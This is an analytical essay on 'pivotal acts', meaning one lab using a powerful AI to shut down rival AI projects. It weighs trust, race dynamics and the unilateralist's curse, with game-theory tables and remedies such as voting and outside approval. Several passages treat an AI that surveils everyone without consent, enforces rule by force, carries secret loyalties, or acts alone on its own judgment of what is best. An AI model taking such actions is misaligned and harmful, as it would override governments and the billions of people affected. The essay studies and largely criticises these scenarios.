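MIRI's draft estimates that if the world gave up its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. Meanwhile, if the computing required kept falling by two-thirds each year, ten years of research would reduce it to about one sixty-thousandth of its starting level. Research would be slower without large computers for testing ideas, but it would not stop. To keep the danger away, the group would have to watch factories and researchers all over the world until alignment was solved. It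 would need governments to do this willingly, or it would have to force them.

Suppose half of all successful acts end the danger permanently, and the other half only buy time and lead to safety if people then reach an agreement. A pessimist who gives such an agreement a 20 percent chance must lower S, the chance of a safe outcome after a success, from 0.8 to 0.48. With B and D both at 0.2, the break-even probability rises from 0.23 to 0.39.

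Agreement could be easier after the act, as the pessimist may argue, because the race would be over and no company would be months away from winning it. If the chance of agreement rose to 70 percent, S would be 0.68 and the break-even probability 0.27. But the governments whose help the group needed would include those whose projects it had just destroyed, and they would have strong reasons to rebuild in secret. An AI powerful enough to carry out the act might also be able to watch everyone without any government's consent. The group would then need much less cooperation, but it would have to rule by force for as long as the danger lasted, whereas Soares had in mind a quick handover.

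## Whether being willing to act already costs trust

Few people in AI safety plan a pivotal act. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch writes that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to believe in the idea in 2022, although he had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted laboratories to shut others down by force. An exposed attempt would therefore come from a small minority, and everyone else could truthfully say they had no part in it. According to this reply, only those who plan an act would lose trust. If that halved the trust loss in the hopeful case, the break-even probability would fall from 0.51 to 0.34.

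People who would never plan a pivotal act may still think that a careful group should carry one out if it ever could. Outsiders might find that willingness almost as worrying as a plan.

### Taking the chance if it comes

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended this kind of willingness in a reply to Critch. He agreed that founding a company to carry out a pivotal act is not necessarily a good idea, but argued that a group that found itself with an AI able to stop every other project should perhaps use it. The group could infer from its position that competitors were probably close behind, and that regulation was too weak, since it had not stopped the group itself. In terms of the break-even formula, the group should lower its estimate of the baseline. The point about regulation is the weakest part of this argument. Regulators may have let the group continue because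 it was careful, and might still stop a careless one.

Alexander proposed a norm that a good person who stumbles into the ability to perform a pivotal act should use it. He did not think this norm would speed up a race. He reasoned that people who want power can attempt a pivotal act with or without it, so it would affect only people who care about humanity's future. Those people should be equally happy for any other well-meaning team to succeed, so they would have no reason to race one another.

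That requires well-meaning teams to recognise each other and to want roughly the same future. In another thread, a commenter distinguished between thinking that humanity needs a pivotal act and recommending one to the companies building the most capable AI. The commenter thought such an act would take very good judgment, and that people who worked on making AI more capable had generally shown bad judgment by doing so. A reader of Critch's post warned that people who urge laboratories to act alone, but have little influence over them, could do harm and achieve little.

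The norm of being willing to act would also make it harder to limit the blame. After one group's attempt failed in public, governments would want to know who else would have done the same. Every laboratory that accepted the norm would have to say that it would have, given the chance. Outsiders would then be right to trust all of these laboratories less, and the loss of trust would grow back toward its original size.

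Alexander has since worked toward cooperation, helping to write Plan A, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project. In *Introducing Plan A*, he calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin. A government negotiating such a regime would want to know whether American laboratories still felt free to act alone.

### Bensinger's case against stigma

Bensinger was more confident than Alexander that the first AGI systems could carry out a pivotal act, and he wanted laboratories to consider the option earlier and plan more around it. His argument against Critch, however, was meant to persuade even people who think an act is probably unnecessary. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance that humanity will need one. If they make the idea shameful, they slightly improve the odds in the futures that don't need an act and give up on those that do. Bensinger thought they should promote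 pivotal processes and also reduce the stigma around pivotal acts, so that humanity could survive in more possible futures.

He compared the situation to the early nuclear age, when a new weapon led governments to adopt mutual assured destruction, a strategy that would have seemed extreme before. He wanted people to study the problem and talk to the major players to find out whether there was an alternative to a pivotal act, rather than make part of the problem taboo. He also offered to publicly encourage people to take pivotal processes seriously, despite his own low expectations of them, if his critics did the same for pivotal acts.

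This is a good defence of discussing pivotal acts. Governments discuss emergency powers in public without frightening their neighbours much, and open debate lets critics look for mistakes. The defence is weaker for laboratories that organise themselves around being able to attempt a pivotal act, because rivals can see whom a laboratory hires and what it builds. One commenter argued that a pivotal act amounts to a weapon, even if it kills nobody, and that people dislike having weapons pointed at them even if the owner means well.

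In another exchange, Critch argued that a project able to perform a pivotal act would alarm other laboratories and institutions long before it was ready. The commenter he was answering allowed for that reaction, but still thought that aiming for one group's act was multiple orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than aiming for an agreement among governments. If the difference is at least a hundredfold, the agreement has at most a 1 percent chance, even if the act were certain to succeed. The diplomacy of 2026 makes a chance that low hard to believe, although it has not yet produced a binding limit.

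### Leaving the decision to the AI

The commenter who argued that an aligned AGI would give its owners sound advice considered two cases. If the AGI is an independent agent with good values, it will do whatever is best, alone or with others, and if it is a tool that obeys its owners, they will ask it what to do. On this argument, rivals can ignore what an organisation says beforehand in either case.

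Someone replied that a pivotal process might prevent anyone from building an autonomous AGI until researchers had solved alignment, so there would be no such adviser to consult. The first commenter accepted this but doubted the process was feasible, and thought a Manhattan Project for the technical problem was more likely to succeed.

Being willing to attempt a pivotal act could still do harm even if the argument is right. The argument implies that any laboratory with an aligned AGI might attempt one, even a laboratory that had sincerely promised not to. Rivals would then have reason to fear every leading laboratory, whatever its stated policy. An AI aligned with its owners might also recommend only what served them best.

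The owners' attitude also affects the advice they get. A group that asks how to stop its competitors will get a different answer from one that asks how to make an agreement work. By the time anyone can ask, years of hiring and planning will have affected which options remain. A laboratory that has stayed on good terms with governments can follow advice to cooperate, but one that everyone fears may be told, correctly, that cooperation is no longer possible.

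### How a known plan could drive a race

A forum post, *Claim*, uses a game to show how credible plans for a pivotal act could make developers race. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to accelerate. If neither does, both get 0. If either does, there is a risk r of a catastrophe worth −1 to both. If there is no catastrophe, one of them builds a friendly AI, worth u₁ to its builder and a smaller amount, u₂, to the other developer. If both accelerate, each is equally likely to be first. The winner immediately takes control of all other AI development, so the world runs the risk only once.

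With the invented values r = 0.3, u₁ = 0.3 and u₂ = 0.1, a developer that accelerates alone can expect 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.09. Its four possible payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −0.23 |
| Accelerate | −0.09 | −0.16 |

Both developers do best if both hold back. But a developer that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too, since a payoff of −0.16 is better than −0.23. The post shows that a race is always an equilibrium, which means neither side can gain by changing course alone. Mutual restraint is also an equilibrium if (1 − r)u₁ is less than r, as it is here.

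The post's author used software to do the algebra and did not check the results carefully. These conditions are correct, but the post is wrong to claim that mutual restraint can never survive a small chance that the other side accelerates by mistake. It can whenever that condition holds. In the example, a developer should hold back as long as it thinks its rival is less than 56 percent likely to accelerate.

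Restraint can therefore last between rivals with only moderate trust in each other. A plan for a pivotal act makes restraint more fragile because it gives the loser more to fear. If the winner would shut down the loser's projects, u₁ might rise to 0.4 and u₂ fall to 0. A developer should then hold back only if it thinks its rival is less than 12.5 percent likely to accelerate. If u₁ equals u₂, as Alexander supposes for well-meaning teams, neither would gain by racing. He and Critch thus disagree partly about whether laboratories would be content for another one to win.

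The post also considers a world in which the winner does not take control, so two racing developers create two separate risks. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 51 percent instead of 30. Because racing is so dangerous, each developer in the example does better by holding back, no matter what its rival does. So in this model, the prospect of a pivotal act makes a race possible, though it also makes the race less dangerous if it happens. The model assumes that the developers are equals who decide only once and know all the payoffs. It also assumes that haste does not raise r, though Critch expects frightened rivals to take more risks.

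In other models too, a larger prize for the winner encourages racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives the winner of a safe race a payoff of 1 and the loser 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A winner prepared to disable the loser would push W toward its maximum. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much of the haste comes from the contest for the prize. In its main scenario, three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, whereas a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. If full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, removing the contest closes over 90 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If the risk is 25 percent, it closes 69 percent. These shares are smaller if Gan first removes the other cause of haste, that each laboratory bears only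 part of the danger it creates. The prize in this model is commercial, so the figures do not include fear of a pivotal act, which would add to the haste.

A known willingness to act could also make careless AI builders more cautious, much as the threat of sabotage is meant to restrain states. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, such deterrence is stable only if each side can see what the others are doing and disrupt it. A laboratory would deter nobody if it kept its willingness secret, but announcing it would invite rivals, including governments, to disable its AI first.

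### The most optimistic group decides

Alexander worried that a team might act before it was sure its own AI was aligned. He thought the team could handle this with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, weighing the risk of acting now against the risk that someone else builds an unaligned AI in the meantime. He asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased in that calculation.

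There may be a problem even if no team is biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who can each do something that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts if they estimate that the act would do good. Some estimates are too high and others too low, so a harmful act still happens if just one person overestimates its value enough. The decision therefore rests with the most optimistic person, which Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse.

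If each of N independent groups has a probability m of wrongly judging a harmful act to be wise, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − m)ᴺ

With ten groups and m at 10 percent, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

| Groups able to act | m = 1% | m = 5% | m = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |

Ten groups may be too many, since only a few companies are near the front. These companies also share research and staff, so their mistakes would often coincide. If their mistakes always coincided, the chance that at least one group makes a mistake would be only 10 percent. But the groups do not need to become able to act at the same time. If the first declines to act, the second may decide differently a few months later. A group also only needs to believe that it can succeed before it tries, which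 makes failed attempts more likely.

According to Bostrom and colleagues, the physicist Joseph Rotblat set off Britain's atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany was building a bomb. He had realised in 1939 that uranium might make one possible and at first decided to tell nobody, but he confided in colleagues when war broke out. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

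### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the unilateralist's curse, one of which is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This would be difficult for groups planning in secret, and some of the evidence might help others build dangerous AI.

The second remedy is for each person to allow for possibly being the most optimistic. Experienced bidders at auctions do something similar, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Suppose both the true value of an act and the errors in people's estimates vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above 0. With two people who could act, the best threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1.

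The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who discuss the curse often overlook this remedy. A rational group would notice that its choice matters only if no other group acts, and that the others' inaction would suggest they all think the act is a mistake. If five groups each judge correctly 75 percent of the time, and four have judged against the act, the chance that the fifth is right to favour it is under 4 percent. But if every group holds back for this reason, inaction no longer reveals what the others think, and the fifth may as well trust its own judgment. The post's solution is for each group that favours the act to go ahead only some of the time, or about 15 percent of the time if there are fifteen groups.

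The post's formulas give these results for fifteen groups that are each right 75 percent of the time, when a mistaken act does as much harm as missing a good one:

| How the groups decide | A harmful act goes ahead | A good act never happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own judgment | 99% | Almost never |
| Each allows for being the most optimistic | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

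Voting helps far more than careful reasoning does. Bostrom and colleagues' third remedy is to let the group decide while keeping one's own opinion, which they summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". People can follow existing laws, hold a vote, or act only if they think a majority of those able to act would agree. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until February 1975, when the Asilomar Conference produced guidelines.

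Bostrom and colleagues anticipate one way in which a vote only among groups able to carry out a pivotal act would be unfair. Groups that thought such acts unwise might never have developed the ability, so they would have no vote. The billions of people affected wouldn't have one either. Following national law would only shift the problem to governments, because the one most favourable to an act could permit it.

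### When everyone has a veto

Supporters of pivotal acts can use similar reasoning in their defense. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse has an opposite, which arises when any one participant can block something good. In Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses. A treaty that needs approval from ten governments has the same weakness. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good agreement, the chance that at least one does is again 65 percent.

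This is a serious problem for the cooperative route, but under a norm of acting alone, the most optimistic party decides instead of the most pessimistic one. Voting would reduce the errors caused by either extreme, although a majority cannot easily bind a nuclear power that disagrees. An exposed attempt also can't be undone, whereas governments can return to a rejected treaty if they have time.

History also includes people who were right to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. A commenter under *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* argues that acting alone has not yet led to really bad outcomes for humanity as a whole. Another commenter replies that technology's effects are increasingly global and irreversible. Ellsberg also gave the public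 information and let people decide what to do, while a pivotal act would take a decision away from almost everyone.

### Making restraint believable

A laboratory that never intends to attack others would like its rivals to know that, but saying so proves little. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, shows how much AI companies currently promise voluntarily. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page pact that relies partly on outside evaluators and that President Trump called "morally binding". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Gan notes that it sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

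Audits could still help if evaluators saw what a company's strongest internal systems were doing. The company could also train those systems to refuse to help attack other AI projects. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers adopt rules against helping with coups, including in the documents that set out how their models should behave. A similar rule could cover attacks on other AI projects. Outsiders would need to test the models the company keeps for itself, because a chief executive might use advanced AI to give a system secret loyalties that others could not detect.

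Another approach is to reduce what a rival loses by coming second. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a catastrophe that would hurt every player equally does not affect the decision to race, because each would suffer it whoever caused it. Windfall clauses could remove the incentive to race by sharing enough of the winner's prize. Gan's model suggests a more radical measure, in which every laboratory publishes its discoveries immediately so that none can get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read it too. In this model, one laboratory's restraint also achieves much less than a rule binding all of them.

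Outside approval would be the most direct check. Suppose a laboratory's AI had to seek approval from three independent bodies before acting against other projects, and each body had a 10 percent chance of judging wrongly. If all three had to agree, they would approve only one in a thousand harmful acts but block 27 percent of necessary ones. If two were enough, they would make each kind of mistake about 3 percent of the time. An approved act would no longer be one group's private decision, and would be closer to the emergency shutdown powers that Critch accepts.

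Giving up pivotal acts altogether would do more harm if humanity turned out to need one. In Bensinger's example, the chance of that is 10 percent. If a willing group would then save the world 30 percent of the time, a binding promise never to act would lower the overall chance of safety by 3 percentage points. To make up for that, the promise would have to raise the chance of safety in the other 90 percent of cases by at least 3.3 points, for example from 50 to 53.3 percent. That seems achievable if the promise makes an agreement between rivals noticeably easier. But if the chance of needing an act were 50 percent, the promise would have to add 30 points in the other half of cases, which is much harder to believe.

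A laboratory might try to avoid this loss of trust by promising to act only in an extreme emergency. But it would probably see an emergency in exactly the situation its rivals fear, when it has a powerful AI and believes that nobody else can be trusted with one. The promise would reassure them more if someone other than the laboratory had to declare the emergency.
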